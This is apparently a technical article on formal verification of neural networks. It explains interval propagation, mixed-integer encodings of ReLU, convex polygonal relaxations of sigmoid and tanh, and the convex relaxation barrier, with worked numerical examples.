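# Convex polygonal relaxation and mixed-integer encodings in neural-network verification

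## What output range analysis asks and why activation functions make it hard

Neural-network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves what a trained network can and cannot output. It establishes limits that hold for every input in a set, usually an infinite one, whereas testing runs the network on a finite number of inputs. Correctness in this field usually means meeting a formal requirement, such as a slightly altered picture keeping its label or a controller's command staying inside its rated limits. It rarely means that the network gives the right answer because, as Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can formally define which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would hardly need the network.

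Such statements are hard to prove because of the activation function, the only non-linear part of a typical network. Convex polygonal relaxation encloses the curve of each activation function in one or more convex polygons and uses an optimisation solver to search over them. *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) presents LayR, a tool built on this idea.

### The question as two optimisation problems

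A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron takes the outputs h of the layer before it, forms a weighted sum plus a constant, x = w·h + c, and applies a fixed function σ to the result, so that y = σ(x). The sum x is the neuron's pre-activation, and σ is its activation function. The output layer usually leaves σ out. Three choices of σ matter here:

- ReLU (rectified linear unit): σ(x) = max(0, x)
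- sigmoid: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
- hyperbolic tangent, or tanh: σ(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1, respectively. If σ were the identity, the network would reduce to a linear map plus a constant, and finding its range over a box of inputs would be easy because the signs of the coefficients would determine which corners of the box give each output's minimum and maximum.

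Output range analysis takes a network f and an input set V, and looks for the minimum and maximum of each output over V. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) adds a tolerance δ. The computed interval must contain every output, and neither end may lie more than δ beyond the true extreme. Gradient ascent finds large outputs quickly, but it can stall at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. The paper's tool, Sherlock, therefore alternates gradient ascent with a solver query for an input in V whose output exceeds the current value by at least δ. Once the solver proves that no such input exists, the current value plus δ is an upper bound.

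Checking the local robustness of a classifier reduces to the same problem. A classifier has one output f_k for each class k, and its label is the class with the largest output. Take an image of class i, and let V contain every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) maximise the difference f_k(v) − f_i(v) over V for another class k. If the maximum is negative, k's output is below i's everywhere in V. If it is positive, the maximising input is an adversarial example, an image in V for which k's output is larger than i's. With ten classes, nine such maximisations determine whether the classifier is robust at that image.

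A robustness test needs to maximise the difference between two outputs. Dutta and colleagues instead use the separate range of each output and state their test as an equivalence, which is too strong. If f_i(v) = v and f_k(v) = v − 0.1 for v between 0 and 1, the two ranges overlap almost completely, but f_k is always less than f_i.

Computing the exact range f(V) often takes too much computation, so most methods compute a set Y that contains f(V) and possibly other values. A method is sound if its computed bounds always contain the true values. If a sound method produces a Y with no forbidden outputs, the network is safe. If Y overlaps the forbidden region, the question stays open, because the overlap may lie entirely outside f(V). A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles.

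Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this difference for a classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. A strong gradient attack found misclassified variants for 4.11% of the test images. The best earlier upper bound on the true figure, from a sound but incomplete method, was 5.82%. Using their complete verifier, they found that the true figure was exactly 4.38%.

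Soundness proofs also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that common bound-propagation methods lose their soundness guarantee for deployed networks, even on a simple sum. The rounding error depends on the order in which the terms are added, and the verifier may use a different order from the deployed network.

### Interval propagation by hand

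The sound method that needs the least computation is interval propagation, which computes lower and upper limits through the network one layer at a time. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying them to the ends of a pre-activation's interval gives the ends of the neuron's output interval.

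Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers:

f(v₁, v₂) = ReLU(v₁ − v₂) + ReLU(v₂) − ReLU(−v₂)

The last two terms always add up to v₂. If both inputs range over [0, 1], the larger of them does too, so the true output range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives the following:

| Hidden neuron | Pre-activation | Bounds [a, b] | Status | Output interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
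| 1 | v₁ − v₂ | [−1, 1] | unstable | [0, 1] |
| 2 | v₂ | [0, 1] | stably active | [0, 1] |
| 3 | −v₂ | [−1, 0] | stably inactive | [0, 0] |

The neuron's pre-activation bounds, [a, b], determine whether it is stable or unstable. If a ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if b ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable. It is linear over the whole input set, so it doesn't make the analysis harder. If a < 0 < b, the neuron is unstable, because the input determines which of the two behaviours applies.

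Adding the output intervals gives [0, 2], twice as wide as the true range. Neuron 1 outputs 1 only at the input (1, 0), and neuron 2 outputs 1 only when v₂ = 1, so no input makes both output 1. Interval propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses the fact that both neurons depend on v₂. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls this the dependency problem. The problem gets worse with depth, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

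Some of this loss is avoidable without optimisation. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) gives an example with v₁ in [1, 3] and v₂ in [2, 4], where two neurons compute 2v₁ + v₂ and v₁ + 2v₂ and the output is the second value minus the first. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the output by [5, 11] − [4, 10] = [−5, 7]. Symbolic interval propagation keeps the expressions instead of replacing them with numbers, so the output simplifies to v₂ − v₁, which gives the exact range [−1, 3].

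It is exact because both neurons are stable. An unstable neuron has no single linear expression to propagate. For example, ReLU(v₁ − v₂) equals zero on one half of the input square and v₁ − v₂ on the other. Huang and colleagues point out that symbolic methods have to use ranges at such neurons, and so lose dependencies again. Sigmoid and tanh are harder still because no part of either curve is straight.

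### Linear programs, integer variables and the solver's search

Constraint-based methods keep the dependencies by encoding the network as a system of constraints and passing it to a solver. A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear expression in real variables subject to linear inequalities. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a polyhedron, and if the polyhedron is bounded and an optimum exists, at least one corner is optimal. Solvers find an optimum in polynomial time and routinely handle LPs with many thousands of variables.

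A linear program can express a weighted sum exactly but not a ReLU with its bend. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can, because it also allows variables that must take whole-number values. A binary variable, restricted to 0 or 1, works as a switch between two sets of linear constraints. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation x in [a, b] and output y, Tjeng and colleagues use

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ b·z, y ≤ x − a(1 − z), z ∈ {0, 1}.

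Setting z = 0 requires x ≤ 0 and y = 0, while z = 1 requires x ≥ 0 and y = x. Together, the two settings reproduce the ReLU exactly.

Solvers handle the binary variables by branch and bound. The network that computes the larger of two numbers is small enough for a reader to follow the whole search. Neurons 2 and 3 are stable, so the problem is to maximise y + v₂, where x = v₁ − v₂, a = −1 and b = 1.

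1. The solver first ignores the restriction on z and lets it take any real value from 0 to 1. This is the LP relaxation, and for a single ReLU it amounts to enclosing the bent line in a triangle. Its optimum is 1.5, at v₁ = v₂ = 1 with y = z = 0.5. The real network outputs 1 at that input, so 1.5 is only an upper bound.
2. Since z came out fractional, the solver branches. With z = 0, the objective becomes v₂, and its maximum is 1.
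3. With z = 1, the objective becomes (v₁ − v₂) + v₂ = v₁, and its maximum is again 1.

Both branches end at a point the network attains, so the maximum is 1 and the search ends after three LPs. In a larger problem, the solver keeps splitting, producing a tree with one LP per node. It keeps the best genuine solution found so far and abandons any branch whose LP bound is no better. The largest bound among the open branches is always a valid upper bound, so a search that runs out of time still gives a sound but looser answer. A robustness query can stop as soon as the sign of the maximum is certain.

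The constants a and b in the encoding must be computed before the search begins. Loose values weaken the LP relaxation and can make a stable neuron look unstable, which adds an unnecessary binary variable. Interval propagation gives initial values. Optimisation-based bound tightening improves on them by minimising and maximising each pre-activation over a relaxed model of the layers before it, which requires two extra optimisation problems per neuron.

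### Why exact answers are expensive

With k unstable neurons the tree can have up to 2^k leaves, and there are strong reasons to think that no method avoids exponential growth altogether. The yes-or-no version of the problem, called reachability, is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP, the class of problems in which a short certificate can confirm every "yes", and is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

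Katz and colleagues announced the result in their 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex, but both halves of the proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original proof used the input itself as the certificate, but did not show that a suitable input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list stating which linear piece each ReLU is on. Once those pieces are fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and a single LP can check it.

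The hardness proof translates 3SAT, the standard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each, into a network with one input per variable. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 1 if at least one of three 0-or-1 terms is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a sum of such expressions counts the satisfied clauses. Because inputs are real numbers, the proof also needs a gadget that restricts them to 0 or 1. The gadget of Katz and colleagues also allowed every value in between. The corrected one, ReLU(½ − v) + ReLU(v − ½) − ½, is zero only at v = 0 and v = 1. Input values that make every gadget zero and the count equal to the number of clauses therefore solve the 3SAT problem.

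The problem remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show it for networks with at most four neurons per layer. With a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For tanh and sigmoid, exact verification leads to equations whose decidability depends on contested hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues recover NP-completeness, at six neurons per layer, by allowing a tolerance: the answer must be correct when the outputs come within δ of the target region or stay more than 2δ away, but either answer is acceptable in between. An enclosure with a controlled error is therefore a sensible target for these functions.

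The worst case is a poor guide to a typical run. One digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were unstable for an average image. That allows more than 10^36 on-off patterns, yet the search visited fewer than two tree nodes per image on average. The network's training had favoured this outcome by minimising a bound derived from an LP relaxation. A network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples instead, had 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the first. A third network, with ten times as many ReLUs as the first but only 312 unstable ones, took 46 seconds. The networks also differed in how many rival labels the verifier could rule out beforehand, so unstable neurons may not account for the whole gap, but total size clearly does not. The pre-activation bounds mattered just as much. When Tjeng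 and colleagues computed them over all possible images rather than the neighbourhood of each image, the first network's average rose to 650 nodes, and its solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

In the two-input example, adding one binary variable lowered the upper bound from 1.5 to the true value of 1 but required solving two more LPs. Using a binary variable for every unstable ReLU is rarely feasible in a network with hundreds of them, and the encoding of a sigmoid neuron stays approximate no matter how many binary variables it uses. In practice, it therefore matters how much each binary variable tightens the bound.

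## One convex polygon around each activation function

The benefit of adding a binary variable depends on how tight the bound is without it. A verifier without binary variables must describe each activation y = σ(x) with linear inequalities alone. Interval propagation uses four, a ≤ x ≤ b and σ(a) ≤ y ≤ σ(b), which enclose the curve in a rectangle and discard the relation between x and y. A polygon with slanted sides preserves part of that relation. The polygon must contain the whole curve between a and b for the bounds to be sound. It must also be convex, because the solutions of a system of linear inequalities form a convex set.

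### Tangents and chords in three cases

Huang and colleagues build the polygon from the tangents at the two ends of the interval [a, b] and the chord, which is the line from (a, σ(a)) to (b, σ(b)). The chord's slope is k = (σ(b) − σ(a)) / (b − a). ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are convex for x ≤ 0 and concave for x ≥ 0, so which construction applies depends on where zero lies relative to the interval.

**Convex stretch (b ≤ 0).** A convex curve lies above its tangents and below its chords, which gives a triangle:

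- y ≥ σ(a) + σ'(a)(x − a)
- y ≥ σ(b) + σ'(b)(x − b)
- y ≤ σ(a) + k(x − a)

**On the concave stretch (a ≥ 0)**, the same three lines apply with the inequality signs reversed. If an end of the interval falls on ReLU's bend, σ' is the slope on the side inside the interval. For a stable ReLU, the three lines then coincide and the polygon reduces to the exact straight line.

**Bounds on both sides of zero (a < 0 < b).** The curve is convex up to zero and concave after it, so the tangent at a is certain to stay below the curve only as far as x = 0. Its height there is

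y_a = σ(a) − aσ'(a),

which is at most σ(0). From the point (0, y_a), Huang and colleagues draw a line to the right end of the curve. The two lower sides are therefore

- y ≥ σ(a) + σ'(a)(x − a)
- y ≥ y_a + (σ(b) − y_a)·x/b

Between 0 and b the curve is concave, so it lies above the chord from (0, σ(0)) to (b, σ(b)). The new line starts no higher than that chord and ends at the same point, so it also lies below the curve. But an LP imposes both inequalities at every x, so each line must also stay below the curve on the other side of zero. This holds if the new line is at least as steep as the tangent, which multiplying out shows is equivalent to k ≥ σ'(a).

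If k < σ'(a), the tangent at a would pass above the point (b, σ(b)) and cut off part of the curve, so the chord is the only lower side. The chord is sound because the curve starts at a with a steeper slope than the chord and keeps getting steeper until zero, so it is above the chord at zero. From zero to b the curve is concave, and it meets the chord at b, so it does not fall below the chord in between.

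The upper sides mirror the lower ones. With y_b = σ(b) − bσ'(b), they are the tangent at b and the line y ≤ y_b + (σ(a) − y_b)·x/a if k > σ'(b), and the chord otherwise. (The formula printed in the paper's manuscript has a and b swapped in these denominators and an extra σ(a). The lines given here follow from the points the paper defines.)

An unstable ReLU makes a good check. Since σ(a) and σ'(a) are both zero, y_a is zero as well, and the lower sides are y ≥ 0 and the line from (0, 0) to (b, b), which is y ≥ x. The chord's slope, b/(b − a), is less than σ'(b) = 1, so the only upper side is the chord:

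y ≤ b(x − a)/(b − a).

The result is the triangle with corners (a, 0), (0, 0) and (b, b). It is the convex hull of the bent line, the smallest convex set that contains it (*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, 2020). Ehlers proposed the triangle for verification in 2017, and it is still a common baseline. For example, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares a newer relaxation with it.

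The triangle's area is −ab/2 and its greatest height, at x = 0, is −ab/(b − a). Halving both pre-activation bounds, a and b, therefore cuts the area to a quarter and the height to a half, which is why verifiers do so much work to tighten them.

### The exact envelope of an S-shaped curve

For sigmoid and tanh, the polygon is sound but can be much larger than necessary. The smallest convex set around the curve has the convex envelope as its lower boundary, the greatest convex function that never exceeds σ on [a, b]. Its upper boundary is the concave envelope, the least concave function that never falls below σ. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, compute both for S-shaped functions. The lower boundary follows the curve from a up to a tie point t and then runs straight to (b, σ(b)), touching the curve at t without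 a kink. The tie point solves

σ'(t) = (σ(b) − σ(t)) / (b − t).

If the equation has no solution between a and zero, the whole lower boundary is the chord, just as in Huang and colleagues' polygon.

For tanh on [−2, 2] the tie point is about −0.77. The straight part of the envelope has slope 0.58 and passes through x = 0 at a height of −0.20. In Huang and colleagues' polygon the lower boundary at x = 0 is the height of the tangent at −2, which is −0.82. The tangent is nearly flat there, so it has hardly risen by the time it reaches zero. A polygon with the same number of sides does far better if the line through the tie point replaces the line from (0, y_a):

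| Enclosure of tanh on [−2, 2] | Area | Greatest vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle from interval propagation | 7.71 | 1.93 |
| Polygon of Huang and colleagues | 3.29 | 1.65 |
| Polygon with lines through the tie points | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact convex hull | 1.23 | 0.40 |

Building the envelope requires solving an equation that has no closed-form solution. Wilhelm and colleagues measured about 0.9 microseconds to build and evaluate the envelopes of a sigmoid, compared with 0.2 for the standard method, which combines relaxations of the elementary operations in the formula. Both times are negligible next to the time it takes to solve an LP. An LP cannot use the curved part of the envelope directly, but one extra tangent recovers most of the area, as the table shows.

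Newer activation functions need more cases. GELU, which GPT-2 and BERT use, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave elsewhere, so its convex envelope on a wide interval has two tie points, with a straight piece at each end.

### Three meanings of "tight"

Many verifiers simplify further and use one line above the curve and one below it. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) says that contemporary bound-tightening algorithms treat general non-linearities with linear bounds of this kind. With one pair of lines per neuron, the verifier can substitute them backwards through the layers to get a linear bound on the output in terms of the network's inputs, without an LP solver. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is y = αx, where α can be any value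 from 0 to 1. For a sigmoid, the verifier can usually choose the slopes of both lines.

Calling one choice "tighter" than another can mean that it gives a smaller area between the boundaries, a smaller vertical gap between them, or a narrower interval at the network's output. Only the output interval determines whether a proof succeeds.

If one polygon lies inside another at every neuron, the LP with the inner polygons gives output bounds that are at least as tight, because every point that satisfies its constraints also satisfies those of the LP with the outer polygons. Adding the tie-point lines shrinks the polygons in this way. Area and vertical gap can also rank polygons that overlap without one containing the other, but in that case a smaller area or gap doesn't guarantee output bounds that are at least as tight.

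Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give a counterexample small enough to check by hand. Two inputs range over [−1, 1], and the output is

7·sigmoid(v₁ − v₂) − sigmoid(v₁ + v₂).

The network is robust if the output is always positive. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], and the true output range is [0.334, 5.666]. Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of parallel lines around the sigmoid:

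| Lines around the sigmoid | Slope | Vertical gap | Area | Computed output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal area | 0.204 | 0.055 | 0.22 | [−0.079, 6.073] |
| Tangents at the two ends | 0.104 | 0.341 | 1.36 | [0.177, 5.817] |

The end tangents enclose about six times the area, with a gap about six times as large, yet they prove robustness and the minimal-area lines don't, because of where the extremes occur. The output is largest at v₁ = 1, v₂ = −1, where the neuron with weight 7 has pre-activation 2 and the other has pre-activation 0. At 2, the minimal-area upper line is about 0.05 too high, which becomes an error of 0.38 after multiplication by the weight. The end tangent touches the curve at that point, so its error there is zero apart from rounding. Its error at 0 is much larger, 0.17, but is multiplied by a weight of only 1. An error adds equally to the area wherever it occurs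 on the interval, whereas the output bound depends on the error at a few points, multiplied by the weights of later layers.

On larger networks the differences are smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran three existing tools on 20 sigmoid networks and averaged the size of the pixel change that each tool could prove harmless. VeriNet, which minimises area, did best on 13 networks, and DeepCert, which in some cases chooses a tangent parallel to the chord, did best on the other seven. The two never differed by more than about 3%. This suggests that neither rule is consistently better, but it is weaker evidence that the choice between them matters much.

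The end tangents never overstate a neuron's output interval. Zhang and colleagues prove that they also give the narrowest output bounds possible with one line above and one below, provided that every weight after the first layer is non-negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign. On one such network with five layers, the end tangents' average proven radius was 0.0091, compared with 0.0071 for both VeriNet and DeepCert. Ordinary networks have weights of mixed signs, and finding the best lines for a whole network of this kind is a non-convex problem when it has several hidden layers.

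The practical alternative is to search for lines that improve the output bound, even if the search finds only a local optimum. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tuned two numbers that control where the tangents touch the curve. The numbers were tuned separately for each image, but every neuron used the same values. This raised the lower bound on the output by 25% on average compared with CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method.

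Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, make the search work for almost any activation function. They fix a slope m and shift the line up until it touches the curve:

y ≤ mx + c, where c is the maximum of σ(x) − mx over [a, b].

The lower line uses the minimum instead. Since the shift makes the line sound for every slope, gradient descent can adjust all the slopes in the network without a new proof at each step. For sigmoid and tanh, the shift has an exact formula. For functions without one, the method encloses the curve once in a piecewise linear envelope, then shifts lines against the envelope. Kern and colleagues also restrict the slopes to those that occur on the boundary of the convex hull, since any steeper or flatter line is worse than some line within that range.

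Their method starts from slopes that give a small area and then optimises them for the output, so its results show how much optimisation improves on the small-area choice. The number of images proved robust, out of 100, rose from 16 to 21 for a tanh network with six layers of 500 neurons, from 29 to 33 for the sigmoid network of the same size, and from 72 to 75 for a smaller convolutional network with GELU. With the activation function Swish, it stayed at 76. Small area was a reasonable starting point in these tests, and improving on it increased the total running time on the tanh network from 201 to 4,953 seconds.

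### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines can only go so far. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, argue that a large family of verifiers has a common limit. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The verifier relaxes each activation separately. It replaces y = σ(x) by a convex function below the curve and a concave function above it, both valid between the pre-activation bounds.
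2. It obtains those pre-activation bounds from the same kind of relaxation, applied to the earlier layers.
3. For a single neuron, the best such pair consists of the convex and concave envelopes, which together form the convex hull of the curve. Relaxing a whole layer at once adds nothing as long as each activation has its own separate pre-activation, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh do.
4. Going over to the dual problem is no way out. Some verifiers attach a price to violating each constraint and optimise the prices. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound obtainable in this way, even from the original network with its exact activations, equals the optimum of the convex-hull relaxation.

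Therefore, no verifier in the family can compute tighter bounds than one that uses the convex hull at every neuron and solves every intermediate bound to optimality. For ReLU networks, that verifier solves an LP with a triangle at each unstable neuron. The limit applies to the bound-propagation methods above, whatever slopes they use.

The network that computes the larger of two numbers is a minimal example of the barrier. Its LP bound is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1, the one unstable neuron has exact pre-activation bounds, and the triangle is the exact hull of that neuron's ReLU. At the LP's optimum, v₁ = v₂ = 1, the neuron has x = 0 and y = 0.5. The triangle must contain this point because it is convex and the point lies halfway between (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which are both on the ReLU's graph. Those two points come from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). But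 the triangle relates only x and y, so the LP can combine y = 0.5 with any input for which x = 0, including (1, 1). *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that rewriting the network can't fix this, because no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has an exact triangle relaxation.

The theoretical limit matters little if it is close to the exact value, so Salman and colleagues measured the gap. They applied optimisation-based bound tightening to every hidden neuron and then solved the LPs for the output. The computation took more than 22 CPU-years in total on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One experiment bounded the robust error on handwritten digits, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some change of at most ε per pixel. The networks in the table have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The reference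 values come from the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues and are given as a range where the verifier reached its one-hour limit on some images.

| Training | ε | Robust error (MILP) | Upper bound, best triangle LP | Upper bound, fast greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
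| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To minimise a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To minimise a relaxed bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the third row, solving every LP to optimality lowered the upper bound by about 10 percentage points but left at least 27 points of excess, which no choice of slopes or better LP solver can remove. The barrier almost disappears for networks trained to have a good relaxed bound. The triangle's weakness therefore depends a great deal on the network, and Salman and colleagues say that the barrier need not matter to someone who can choose how the network is trained.

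In their other experiment, they looked for the largest pixel change that leaves an image's label intact. On digits, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest change that the LPs could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which a gradient attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. This evidence is weaker because it covers only ten images per dataset and because the attack may have missed smaller changes that would also have succeeded, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

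All of these measurements concern ReLU, although the theorem also covers sigmoid and tanh. Results from Kern and colleagues suggest a similar problem for smooth functions. On a CIFAR-10 network with GELU, they proved 21 images robust using optimised lines, while an attack found no counterexample for 60. The barrier accounts for an unknown part of this 39-image difference, because the attack may have missed some counterexamples and one line on each side is looser than the full hull.

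A verifier can get past the barrier by dropping one of the premises. It can relax several inputs or neurons jointly, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* does for all the inputs of a single ReLU. It can also drop convexity by cutting [a, b] into segments and drawing a separate polygon around the function on each segment. For tanh on [−2, 2], a single cut at zero gives two triangles with a total area of 0.92, compared with 1.23 for the convex hull. The union of the triangles isn't convex, so a linear program needs binary variables that select one of them.

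## Encoding several polygon segments with binary variables

The encoding below selects one polygon per neuron. It comes from Huang and colleagues, with one added constraint that is only implicit in their printed formula.

### Switching polygons on and off

Take a neuron with pre-activation bounds [a, b] and ω segments.

1. Cut the interval at points a = a₀ < a₁ < … < a_ω = b. Huang and colleagues space them evenly.
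2. Build a polygon over each segment [aᵢ₋₁, aᵢ] from tangents and chords, as if the segment were the whole interval. Write each side as g(x, y) ≤ 0.
3. Give each segment a binary variable zᵢ and require z₁ + … + z_ω = 1, so that exactly one of them is 1.
4. Replace each side of polygon i by g(x, y) ≤ M(1 − zᵢ), where M is a large constant. If zᵢ = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the side applies. If zᵢ = 0, the constraint is too loose to exclude anything. This device is called big-M.
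5. Confine x to the chosen segment with a₀z₁ + … + a_ω₋₁z_ω ≤ x ≤ a₁z₁ + … + a_ωz_ω.

The encoding is sound because it keeps every point of the curve. Any x between a and b lies in some segment, and setting that segment's variable to 1 makes (x, σ(x)) a solution. The maximum of the MILP is therefore never below the network's true maximum. With ω = 1, the only binary variable must equal 1, so the MILP reduces to the single-polygon linear program. Huang and colleagues prove that the bound converges to the true maximum as ω grows.

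Step 5 is missing from the printed formula. For sigmoid and tanh the omission is harmless, because an upper and a lower side of the polygon cross at each end of the segment, so no y satisfies both beyond that point. The formula also has a stray variable z₀ in the sum. If the formula is read literally, setting z₀ = 1 would switch off every polygon.

When ReLU is split at zero, however, its two polygons collapse to the lines y = 0 and y = x, which do not limit the range of x. For example, f(x) = x − ReLU(x) has a maximum of 0 for x between −1 and 1. Without step 5, a solver can select the left segment, where y = 0, and still set x = 1, which gives an output of 1. The single triangle gives the correct maximum because it includes the constraint y ≥ x, so two segments without step 5 produce a worse bound than one. With step 5, selecting the left segment forces x ≤ 0, and the encoding is exact.

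### ReLU with one binary variable

A ReLU cut at zero needs far fewer constraints than the general recipe produces. The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x hold on both segments, so they need no switch. That leaves y ≤ 0 on the left and y ≤ x on the right. Since z₁ + z₂ = 1, the single variable z = z₂ can control both:

y ≤ M₁z and y ≤ x + M₂(1 − z).

When z = 1, the first inequality must allow outputs up to b, so M₁ must be at least b. When z = 0, the second must allow an output of 0 even at x = a, so M₂ must be at least −a. With the smallest permitted values, M₁ = b and M₂ = −a, the inequalities become y ≤ bz and y ≤ x − a(1 − z). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, these are the four constraints of Tjeng and colleagues.

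Step 5 is now redundant, because these constraints already keep x on the side of zero that z selects. Huang and colleagues estimate that an MILP for 10,000 ReLUs would contain 20,000 integer variables, which matches one variable per segment. The four-constraint encoding needs at most half as many, and none for stable neurons.

If z may take any value from 0 to 1, these constraints describe the triangle. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) calls this a folklore result and proves it directly. For a fixed x, the limit bz rises with z while the limit x − a(1 − z) falls, so the largest possible y occurs where the two are equal, at z = (x − a)/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1. Substituting this value gives the chord, y ≤ b(x − a)/(b − a). The original constraints already include the other two sides.

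### Choosing the constants

Constants above the minimum leave the MILP's answer unchanged, but they weaken the relaxation the solver starts from. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, the unstable neuron's pre-activation has bounds [−1, 1], and the LP relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. If the only known bounds were [−10, 10], the relaxed constraints would allow y = 5 at x = 0, and the LP bound would rise to 6. Branching on z would still bring it down to 1. In a network with many such neurons, though, loose constants mean the solver has to search further before it can discard a branch. Huchette and colleagues note that the relaxation can be arbitrarily bad even with a fixed number of inputs.

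With curved activations, each side of each polygon can have its own constant. The smallest valid one is the largest amount by which any corner of the other polygons violates that side. For tanh on [−2, 2] cut at zero, the left triangle needs these constants:

| Side of the left triangle | Smallest valid constant |
|---|---|
| Tangent at 0: y ≥ x | 1.04 |
| Tangent at −2: y ≥ −0.823 + 0.071x | 0 |
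| Chord: y ≤ 0.482x | 0.46 |

The tangent at −2 also lies below the right triangle, so its constraint can always be enforced. If a verifier used M = 10 for every side, the relaxed polygons would allow every y between −5 and 5 at x = 0, and only the interval bounds, −0.964 ≤ y ≤ 0.964, would restrict y there.

Big-M constraints can also encode max pooling, which image networks use to output the largest of a small group of values x₁, …, xₙ. The constraints are y ≥ xⱼ and y ≤ xⱼ + M(1 − zⱼ) for every j, where the zⱼ are binary and exactly one equals 1. The encoding is exact because y must equal the selected value and be at least as large as all the others. A group of 2 × 2 pixels takes four binary variables. In their version without binary variables, Huang and colleagues keep only y ≥ xⱼ and the interval bounds, so the upper bound on y is a constant that doesn't vary with the xⱼ.

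### Fractional variables and the convex hull

At the start of branch and bound, while all binary variables may still be fractional, extra segments help much less than they appear to. The points (x, y) that the relaxed constraints allow form a convex set containing every segment's polygon. With any encoding of the segments, this set must therefore contain the convex hull of the polygons' union.

Some encodings have a linear relaxation equal to the convex hull. One of them gives each segment its own copy (xᵢ, yᵢ) of the variables, with x = x₁ + … + x_ω and y = y₁ + … + y_ω. A side y ≤ px + q of polygon i becomes yᵢ ≤ pxᵢ + qzᵢ, and the limits on x become aᵢ₋₁zᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ aᵢzᵢ. If zᵢ = 0, both xᵢ and yᵢ must be zero. If the zᵢ can be fractional, (x, y) is an average of points from the polygons with weights z₁, …, z_ω, and the set of all such averages is the convex hull. This encoding needs no constant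 M, but it adds 2ω continuous variables per neuron. Huchette and colleagues report that the corresponding encoding for ReLU neurons often performs worse in practice than its tightness suggests.

For tanh on [−2, 2], the areas of the regions show how much depends on integrality:

| Region | Area |
|---|---|
| One polygon of Huang and colleagues | 3.29 |
| Two triangles, fractional variables | 1.83 |
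| Four triangles, fractional variables | 1.39 |
| One polygon with lines through the tie points | 1.28 |
| Exact convex hull of the curve | 1.23 |
| Two triangles, variables 0 or 1 | 0.92 |
| Four triangles, variables 0 or 1 | 0.22 |

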